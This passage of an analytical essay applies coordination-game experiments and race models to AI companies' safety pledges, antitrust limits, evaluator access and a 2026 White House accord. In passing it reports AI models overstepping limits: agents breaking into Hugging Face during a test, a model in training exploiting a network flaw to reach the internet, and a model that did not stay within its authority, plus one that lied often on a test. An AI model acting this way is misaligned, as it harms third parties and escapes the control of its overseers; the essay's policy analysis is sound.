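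The line was either known to be 15 tokens per person or equally likely to be any whole number in a range. For groups where only the total counted, the experimenters multiplied these figures by ten. Everyone first played once without communicating or learning the result. They then joined new groups, posted non-binding pledges and proposals, and played again. The table shows the average chance of reaching the line with pledges.

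| Danger line per person | Every member must reach it | Only the total must reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 60% |
| 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

When the line was known, the chance without pledges was 30% in both kinds of group. Pledges therefore helped the weakest-link groups a great deal, but only if people knew where the line was. When it could be anywhere from 10 to 20, pledges raised the chance from 2% to only 15%.

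Average contributions barely changed with the uncertainty. The damage came from the 5% of players in the weakest-link groups who contributed nothing when the range was wide. At that rate, about 40% of groups of ten would include at least one such player.

The experiment had only eight or ten groups in each version, and players didn't learn the results of either round until the end. Still, the drop from 90% to 15% is very large. Uncertainty had no significant effect in the groups where only the total counted.

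In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when people didn't know where the dangerous threshold was. He expects the same problem in AI safety, where developers disagree about how much risk is too much. But those experiments added up everyone's contributions, and the collapse didn't recur in Vienna under the same rule, possibly because people there mostly kept their pledges. In one of the earlier experiments, people contributed only about half of what they had pledged. The Vienna results support his worry more strongly if AI safety depends on the weakest link than if it depends on everyone's combined effort.

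### The case for a race

In the minimum-effort game, a player gains nothing by putting in less effort than everyone else. Critics of the weakest-link reading can reply that an AI developer that takes less care than its rivals gains customers, investment and perhaps a decisive lead.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

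Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with n equally placed teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance at

**s = μ ÷ (e × n)**

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose full safety. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams choose full safety, but five still face a 60% chance of disaster.

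When e × n is greater than μ, a team gains by choosing slightly less than full safety even if it is certain that all its rivals will choose full safety, so the result doesn't depend on mistrust. If the teams are equally capable, the least careful one sets the risk for everybody, as in a weakest-link game, but here it also wins the prize.

More recent work repeats the claim that safety puts developers at a competitive disadvantage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the opinions of 272 experts, describes a collective-action problem in which a developer that slows down loses ground to competitors, while society at large gets the benefit. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it doesn't show how much ground the developer would lose.

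*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) had pairs of people race each other by repeatedly choosing between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

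The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the pair. People often chose unsafe development even at 90%, and not significantly less often than at 60%. The odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to make more unsafe choices, but the evidence for this is weaker than the title suggests, because the effect of race position was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. All of these patterns come from exploratory analyses run after the data failed to support the hypotheses registered in advance.

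The experiment also leaves out the shared harm. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the only danger a careless opponent posed to a careful player was losing. Yet people copied each other's unsafe choices. If AI developers copy each other's shortcuts, we can't tell from this which game they are in, because players would copy each other in both games.

### How much competition does it take?

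The following example is an illustration and doesn't come from a published model. It adds a competitive term to the payoff rule of the minimum-effort game:

**payoff = b × (group minimum) − c × (own effort) + K + r × (average effort − own effort)**

The new number r is what a developer gains for each step its effort is below the average. Developers above the average lose the same amount in total, so the term only moves money between developers. When everyone chooses the same effort, the term is zero and the payoffs match the 1990 table.

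Suppose n developers all choose the same effort, and one of them goes down a step. It saves c and loses b, as before. Its own effort has fallen by 1 and the average by 1/n, so it also gains r(1 − 1/n). High common effort therefore remains an equilibrium only if

**b ≥ c + r(1 − 1/n)**

With b = 20, c = 10 and five developers, this becomes 20 ≥ 10 + 0.8r, which fails once r exceeds 12.5. The table compares several values of r, and its last column assumes, as in the earlier calculation, that the others choose either 7 or 1.

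| r | Payoff from choosing 1 when the other four choose 7 | How sure a developer must be that all four will choose 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 50% |
| 5 | 94 | 70% |
| 10 | 118 | 90% |
| 12.5 | 130 | 100% |
| 15 | 142 | No level of certainty is enough |

A developer that chooses 7 earns 130 if all the others do too. As long as r is no more than 12.5, it can't earn more by choosing a lower number, so everyone choosing 7 is still the efficient equilibrium. But competition makes that equilibrium harder to reach. When r is 10, each of the four others has to be about 97% likely to choose 7 for choosing 7 to be worthwhile, compared with 84% without competition.

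When r is above 12.5, trust alone cannot sustain high effort. If r is 15, a developer that is certain its rivals will choose 7 earns 142 by choosing 1 and only 130 by choosing 7. Each rival has the same incentive, so all of them choose 1 and earn 70. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and announcements and leaders' speeches would no longer be enough, because they work by making people more confident in each other.

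A binding rule could still work. Under the Innsbruck institution, the lowest proposal becomes every member's effort. If all five developers join, none can be below the average, so the competitive term disappears and proposing 7 doesn't lower any developer's payoff.

Nobody has measured b, c or r for real developers, and the values probably differ between pledges. A promise to share accident reports gives rivals little advantage, while a developer that promises to pause for six months could lose its lead. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, similarly treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. It therefore makes more sense to classify each pledge separately than to classify AI safety as a whole.

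### When rivals can respond

A developer that undercuts the others may face their response in later rounds. In the example with an r of 15, suppose all five developers choose 7 until one undercuts, then choose 1 in every later round. The one that undercuts gains 12 once and loses 60 in each later round. The threat keeps everybody at 7 as long as each round has at least a one-in-six chance of being followed by another.

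The others must also notice undercutting in time. If each further round has an even chance of happening, undercutting is worthwhile when rivals take three rounds to respond, but not when they take two.

Fudenberg and Koh analyse this problem in much more detail. Their two firms can race, slow down or stop at any moment. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a rate β. What the firms do depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous it is to race ahead of safety. In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1, and safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development. Their formulas then give three ranges:

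| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not lasting restraint |
| 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
| Above 1 | Keeping pace with safety, but not constant racing |

The middle range looks most like a minimum-effort game. At a hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms each earn about 16% more by keeping pace with safety than by racing. But a firm can't get this gain alone. In the paper's example, a leader that slows down against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing immediately.

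Unlike in a minimum-effort game, restraint in the middle range can depend on the rival's reaction. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which firms can hide new models for a while before deploying them. If the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff, restraint lasts only when this delay is short enough, because a long delay lets a firm build up a lead before its rival learns that the race has started. In the top range, restraint can survive any delay, because the hazard is great enough to deter a firm even if its rival can't see its new models.

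The model shows that shared danger can turn a race into a problem of trust without government help. How far this applies to real developers is uncertain, because the model has only two firms, and pairs have coordinated much better than larger groups in the laboratory. Both firms in the model also know how large the risk is, whereas real developers disagree about it.

Mengesha reports that Anthropic has said it could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without them. A player in a minimum-effort game would behave similarly, keeping effort high while the others do and matching them if they drop. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a developer would have no reason to wait for a rival to lower its safeguards first. But the same rule makes sense as a threat in a repeated race, and a developer could announce it simply to sound reasonable.

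### Unlike players who can't see each other

Players in the experiments usually all face the same payoffs, but developers differ in how much a catastrophe worries them, how much safety costs them and how far ahead they are. Like the island owner who wants only a low dike, a single developer that doesn't find safety worth the cost would keep the group's minimum low, however much the others trusted each other.

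Private information makes the problem worse. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg analyse a weakest-link game in which each player knows only its own cost of effort. The game still has several equilibria, but even the best one is inefficient. An observer also can't tell whether a developer that does little doubts its rivals or finds safety expensive.

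Developers' positions in the race matter too. In the equilibrium where firms show restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that is behind develops at full speed until it catches up, and only the leader may slow down for it. A pledge by all developers to slow down equally would put the follower at a disadvantage that this arrangement avoids.

In most of the experiments, players at least learned the group minimum after each round. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes developers' safety practices, testing and governance as highly opaque. A developer can also be careless for a long time without causing a visible accident, so an absence of disasters is weak evidence of the lowest effort in the industry.

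Making capabilities visible could either weaken or support restraint. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with two teams and μ and e both equal to 1, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when teams learn their own capabilities. When they also know each other's, a team with a narrow lead cuts safety to protect it. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose their safety only once, so they can't use what they learn to respond to a rival that speeds up. Neither model examines the effect of seeing safety effort itself, which corresponds to what players could observe in the laboratory.

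Mengesha thinks developers most need to know how the others would react in an emergency. They have said what would trigger stricter safeguards at their own companies, but he finds no common plan for what would happen next. He proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies file plans of the form "if this happens, we will do that". Officials could compare the plans and point out gaps.

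He describes the underlying problem both as uncertainty about others' responses and as free-riding on a public good. A registry that only made plans visible would help with the uncertainty. He further suggests that companies should forfeit a bond if they don't do what they said they would. This could also help with free-riding, because breaking a promise would cost them money.

### How many players, and how many chances?

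*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Coordination is already difficult at that size, since most groups of six in Weber's collection of results fell to the lowest effort.

The list also leaves out xAI and all Chinese developers. The risk of misuse depends on how many developers could offer a dangerous capability, and that number probably grows as the cost of building a model with that capability falls. Extra competitors usually increase the danger in the race model too, though Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions when teams know only their own capability.

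Groups in the experiments could fail and try again. The groups in Auckland played five poor rounds before they heard the message that helped them. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody in a position to try again, and a developer that won a decisive lead could also end the game. In either case, the threat of future retaliation would no longer deter developers.

A disaster that ends the game also gives developers a stronger reason to be careful, since they would lose all their future profits. This means a higher b in the example above. But developers couldn't learn from such a disaster. Mengesha argues that they therefore can't learn to coordinate through experience, as regulators did in older industries, and need to be coordinating before a major failure. Smaller accidents could still give them some practice.

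### Are developers allowed to coordinate?

Unlike the players in Auckland and Innsbruck, competing companies have to worry about the law when they follow a common instruction or sign up to a binding rule. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements under the rule of reason. They normally condemn some kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or restrict output, as illegal per se, which means without considering the benefits.

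A joint pause in AI development could look like an agreement to restrict output. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers pause when tests find dangerous capabilities in a model:

| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to notify each other and pause | Considerable; possibly illegal per se |
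| Shared auditor | Each developer signs with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause if one model fails | Unclear; the rule of reason might apply |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None |

The private arrangements that bind developers most closely to each other are therefore the ones that carry real legal risk. In the laboratory, binding steps worked better than talk. But antitrust law pushes developers that want to avoid this risk towards voluntary pauses, which give their rivals the least assurance. A legal requirement would avoid this conflict, but it would not be a voluntary pledge.

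The law could also stop developers from directly limiting competition among themselves. If they agreed not to undercut each other's prices so that all could afford more safety research, a court could treat the agreement as price fixing. Courts have good reason to be suspicious, since companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high or protect themselves from new competitors.

It is hard to say how much cooperation antitrust law prevents. Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what they allow. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, but only those already released. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may be the reason, but the companies could equally have wanted to keep unreleased models secret from a competitor. Felstead also accepts that many safety projects would probably survive a legal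 challenge, so uncertainty about the law may deter developers more than the law itself.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for sharing information even among competitors where necessary. Congress has already protected companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats, and Felstead proposes a similar exemption for AI risks. Pauses would need a separate change because an existing law that makes joint research less risky for companies excludes agreements to restrict output. He suggests an exception for temporary pauses tied to specific dangers.

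US regulators could also replace their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. In the meantime, developers can ask the Department of Justice to review a specific proposal before they act on it.

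## What do the experiments predict for AI safety pledges, and what has happened so far?

The experiments predict that safety pledges weaken when each developer keeps its own pledge and can't see how well the others keep theirs, and that pledges hold better when a few developers take the same checkable step together. Between the Seoul summit in 2024 and early 2026, several companies fell short of their pledges or weakened them. Since July 2026, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have made some sacrifices for safety, mostly after accidents with their own models.

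### Six predictions

All six predictions assume that developers want to avoid the same harm and that none of them gains by undercutting the others. If developers do gain by undercutting, pledges should also weaken, but seeing rivals keep theirs wouldn't stop the decline.

If developers keep their pledges separately and can't see each other's effort, standards should gradually fall to the level of the weakest, as effort did in nearly every laboratory group of eight or more. This prediction assumes that the least careful developer sets the risk for everyone. It would be wrong if the strictest developers kept up expensive safeguards for years alongside a rival that clearly had none.

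In the experiments, fixed pairs did much better than larger groups, so pledges among fewer developers should hold at a higher standard. The relevant group is every developer that could cause the harm, including those that didn't sign, so a pact between two companies achieves little if ten others could release the same dangerous model. If broad pledges regularly outlasted narrow ones about the same danger, that would be evidence against this prediction.

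The experiments suggest that one developer's good example won't be enough to raise the others' safety efforts, and that the developer will eventually give up if nobody follows. In the harsher version of the game, leaders who chose first failed to revive any group whose effort had already collapsed. An example should work better when there are only one or two followers. Without an agreement or outside pressure, several rivals are unlikely to copy an expensive safeguard and then keep it.

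Safety steps that developers take publicly, simultaneously and in a form others can check should work better than statements of intent. Players in Auckland did better when they heard a message together than when each read it alone, and players at Chapman University did better when they could all see one another's choices. These results apply to AI developers only if rivals can see the safety effort itself soon enough to respond. The prediction would be wrong if companies dropped audited commitments as readily as unaudited ones.

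The experiments predict that newcomers who don't share the others' history will lower the standard, as uninformed entrants did in Weber's growing groups. A new AI developer matters only once its models could cause the harm the pledges are meant to prevent. If such a developer adopted the older companies' standards from the start, with no law requiring it, that would be a counterexample to the prediction.

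The experiments suggest that excluding a careless developer will protect the others only if the excluded developer can no longer cause the harm. Exclusion worked in the Maastricht experiment, where a dropped partner's effort stopped counting. It didn't raise earnings by itself in the Valencia experiment, where the excluded player's contribution still counted. If developers excluded a rival whose models remained dangerous and still kept their own standards high, that would contradict this prediction.

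The behavior of a handful of firms over two years cannot confirm a laboratory result, because the AI industry counts as one observation, as each group in the experiments did, and there is no second industry to compare it with. Events can still contradict a prediction or show that one of its conditions doesn't hold.

### Promises made in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework stating which risks it would consider intolerable and what it would do as a model approached them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

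Gallagher describes how four of them have behaved since in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Her organisation, the Midas Project, tracks changes to companies' safety policies. She wants outsiders to write the standards, so she has a reason to stress the failures, but she gives dates and figures that others can check.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did worst. Its draft framework of February 2025 consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came out in August, six months after the deadline. That version barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. One week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. It argued that the limit didn't apply to a model meant for coding. A later xAI model scored 49%, just inside the limit.

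The other cases are harder to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Gallagher thinks this should have triggered safeguards against the model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that these safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The same month, Google released a much stronger version of its Deep Think system and pointed to evaluations of an older model, though it later said it had done additional ones.

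Gallagher concludes that rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest. The laboratory prediction is nearly the same, but her cases don't show convergence yet. They show companies finding ways around their own frameworks, which still differ a lot. In the experiments, players lowered their numbers because they had heard how low the group minimum was, whereas none of the companies mentioned a rival in its excuse. OpenAI blamed unclear wording, Google relied on earlier tests, and xAI claimed an exemption.

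The decline has also been slower than in the laboratory, where all seven large groups in 1990 had reached the bottom after three rounds. If a round is one generation of models, developers have had more than three rounds since Seoul, and their safety effort is still well above zero. Twelve frontier companies still published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though it found the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain.

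xAI is the closest thing in this story to a newcomer, since Musk founded it in 2023, years after OpenAI and DeepMind began. It knew what the older companies had promised, so it resembles Weber's informed entrants. Those did better than uninformed ones, yet the minimum had still fallen in six of his nine groups by the time they reached full size. But xAI may have behaved as it did because it thought the safeguards weren't worth their cost. That would be a difference in payoffs, and more trust wouldn't fix it.

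### When a rival is less careful

Some developers have written down in advance what they will do if a competitor is careless. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what safeguards they require. The April 2025 version lets OpenAI lower those safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, then announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

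This resembles a player who learns the group's minimum and lowers their effort towards it, except that OpenAI promises to stay just above it. In a minimum-effort game, that extra effort would be wasted. If several developers had such a clause, a single careless company could give all of them grounds to lower their safeguards to just above its own level without breaking a pledge. The duty to announce the change is an improvement on the experiments, where players switched to lower numbers without notice.

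The clause may change, because OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The month before, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%, which gives a rough idea of how much extra computing a developer's safety effort can require.

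Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally went further than OpenAI's framework. If a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have a certain safeguard in place or pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post that the company had several years of history and that its commitments had held up pretty well so far. At the time, Anthropic was still at the second of the policy's safety levels.

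Version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to Gallagher, Anthropic's chief scientist Jared Kaplan told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

The record matches the experiments most closely in Anthropic's case. Anthropic set an example for more than two years, and the other companies wrote frameworks but didn't all accept comparable limits. Anthropic then loosened its own. In the experiments, leaders who chose high effort and saw others hold back mostly lowered their effort too.

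Kaplan's explanation fits both a weakest-link game and a race, though. In a weakest-link game, Anthropic would give up on pausing because a pause does little to reduce the danger if others go ahead anyway. In a race, the reason would be that Anthropic loses customers and possibly its place at the frontier. We can't tell from Amodei's later calls for everyone to slow down which reason matters more, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everybody to cooperate. We would learn more from a case where a developer can verify that its rivals are holding back and then has to decide whether to speed up.

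Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. He said the original policy put Anthropic under enormous pressure to declare that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, because admitting they had them could force a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Players in the experiments didn't have this problem, because effort was a number on a screen and they couldn't dispute its value.

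METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has since provided some evidence on those judgements. In November 2026, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, saying that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appears to have been crossed, as Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

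This suggests that a threshold can't coordinate anyone well if the developer alone decides when its model has reached it, though it doesn't show bad faith.

### Opening the doors to evaluators

In September 2026, one developer did respond to another's example. On 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage. The evaluators would report incidents, examine training as well as finished models, and check whether the company followed its own safety practices. Amodei proposed this for every frontier company but said that Anthropic would do it regardless. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would too.

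That is evidence against the prediction that one example isn't enough. The evidence is only moderate because two close rivals are more like a pair than a group of six, and pairs coordinated more easily in the laboratory. The companies also differed in how they carried out the pledge.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in October 2026 that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*). CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that it is the only team so far in the highest of three access tiers. A month later, OpenAI named four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) sets out many of their terms, and Transluce gives its own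 account as an evaluator in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October | 16 November |
| Evaluators | METR, with narrower access for others | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR, Transluce |
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, data and records, depending on the assessment |
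| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI decides in advance whom Apollo may talk to |
| Publishing | No prior approval, but Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information | Apollo can't use what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's programme but thinks it clearly falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, makes the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She points out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"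 doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can also approve the individual members of the research teams.

OpenAI matched the announcement within a day and part of the substance within about two months. In the experiments, leaders who could only suggest a number also tended to choose a lower one than they had suggested. But because both companies published their terms, anybody can see differences that a bare promise to "cooperate with evaluators" would have hidden.

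Outside evaluation depends heavily on whether employees feel free to talk to evaluators. In October, OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the firings may make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators.

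Anthropic's openness has limits too. METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research inside the company, in a project that began before the September pledge and was separate from it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions.

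Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could have shown other developers how to go faster.

A developer that sees how a rival trains its models may be able to copy it, so full openness would make it easier for developers to trust each other but also easier to race. The experiments did not have this problem. A player at Chapman University who could see that five others were choosing 7 learned nothing that gave them an advantage over those players. One reasonable solution is for an evaluator to see everything and publish only its conclusions, provided that the rivals believe the evaluator.

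Gyges doubts that they should, arguing that METR has close social ties to Anthropic's staff, too few people for the job, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take back. Business ties raise similar questions about Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had written in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

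Embedded evaluators also have a precedent that treated companies more alike. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and told it how the company used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each participant and a public one, and it designed the exercise to be repeated regularly. Several developers opened up to the same outsider at the same time, which is closer to the conditions that worked in the experiments than two companies negotiating separate terms. The exercise also came months before the September pledges, so the incidents of the summer can't explain why companies agreed to it.

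Amodei's essay also called for developers to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR found that Anthropic's own models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The difference between the two halves of the essay makes sense if the structure of the game varies from pledge to pledge. A developer gives up little of its lead by letting evaluators in, so Anthropic could go first. But a developer could lose its lead by slowing down, and Anthropic has asked the others to slow down with it.

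### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI took several costly steps that nobody else had to match. In August 2026, it paused training for two weeks on models meant for release and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a flaw in the network settings and got limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report.

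OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes this decision and the halt in training.

In a minimum-effort game, a player who alone goes above the minimum pays for the extra effort and gets nothing back. By that logic, OpenAI should have waited for the other developers. The simplest explanation for why it didn't is that these dangers weren't purely a weakest-link problem. When an OpenAI model breaks into another company's systems, OpenAI faces the lawsuits and the investigation however careful its rivals are, so it had good reason to fix the fault on its own.

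The pauses therefore provide only limited evidence about pledges. They show that a frontier developer can stop for days or weeks when its own models misbehave, but not that it would stop for months to prevent a harm that rivals could cause anyway. The laboratory results are most discouraging in the latter case.

Both training pauses ended, and OpenAI kept releasing other powerful models. On 5 November it launched GPT-6 Cyber, which finds and exploits security flaws and has OpenAI's highest cybersecurity risk rating, "Critical". CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers got access at first, with more to follow over the coming weeks. OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards at this level, and limiting access is one. The limited release is some evidence against a collapse of standards, although rivals could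 undo the benefit by releasing similar models to everyone.

### Six signatures at the White House

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check the controls, and bring in an independent outside evaluator, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). A board committee also provides oversight.

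In one way, the accord follows what worked in the experiments. All six companies signed the same document on the same day in front of the press, so each knows what the others agreed to and knows that the others know it too. The message in the Auckland experiment worked best under similar conditions.

But that message specified exactly which number to choose. The accord calls for controls, auditors and committees but doesn't set how strict the controls must be, so a company can comply with either a demanding audit or a lenient one. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

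The signatories have since added dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting with officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date. Common deadlines help because the other five companies can see when one misses a deadline. It was too early in December to tell whether the companies would keep to the accord.

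If the companies meet the dates, the experiments suggest watching the content of their internal standards. Each company writes its own, so the standards could still drift towards the weakest while all six formally comply.

The pledges with fewer signatories are more specific, as the experiments predict. The two-company pledge on evaluators is the most specific, the six-company accord is vaguer, and the Seoul commitments, with sixteen signatories, let each company choose its own thresholds. However, these are only three cases, and the smaller pledges also came later. Companies that had just seen AI agents attack Hugging Face might have promised more regardless of how many signed.

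Exclusion has had no clear test. xAI does not appear on Felstead's list of Frontier Model Forum members, but that may be its own choice, and its absence doesn't stop anyone from using its models. The accord also leaves out Chinese developers. The American companies could refuse to share safety research with them, but a dangerous Chinese model would still threaten everyone.

### Other reasons for the same behaviour

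The summer's incidents may simply have made developers value safety more, which would be a rise in the benefit b in the payoff rule. Effort could then rise even if developers trusted each other no more than before. Suppose six developers have the 1990 payoffs and b doubles from 20 to 40 while the cost of effort stays at 10. To choose high effort, a developer would then need to think each of the other five was about 76% likely to choose it, down from 87%.

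The timing supports this explanation, since OpenAI's pauses closely followed its own incidents and didn't follow any rival's pause. If the explanation is right, effort should fade as people forget the attack on Hugging Face, unless new accidents remind them. More hopefully, effort in the bonus experiments mostly stayed high after the experimenters cut the bonus again. The attack might have a similarly lasting effect because, like a rise in the bonus, everyone noticed it at once.

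Laws could also explain part of the record, especially why no large developer has dropped its safety framework altogether. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice take on similar obligations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* treats publication as already required by state law.

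A legal floor raises the worst outcome without making the best one easier to reach. Suppose a law bans efforts below 3 in a game with the 1990 payoffs. If everyone chooses 3, each player earns 90, instead of the 70 they would earn if everyone chose 1. A player who chooses 7 earns 130 if all the others do too, but only 50 if one of them chooses 3. Choosing 7 is therefore still worthwhile only if the player is more than 50% sure that all the others will choose it. A group that would have settled at 1 will probably settle at 3.

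Anthropic's behaviour around SB 53 looks a bit like this. Gallagher reports that shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with it. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and a few weeks later Anthropic dropped the most demanding of them. A company has a reason to promise less once a court can enforce its promises. The penalty is small, at most $1 million per violation, so fear of fines probably did little to raise standards either.

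The floors also don't cover every company. According to Lawfare, provisions of both state laws apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. That threshold sensibly spares small firms, but it could also exempt a newcomer with a dangerous model and few customers. The White House has meanwhile asked Congress to override state AI laws without replacing them with federal requirements for safety frameworks. If Congress does so and companies keep their frameworks anyway, the state laws weren't the reason companies kept them.

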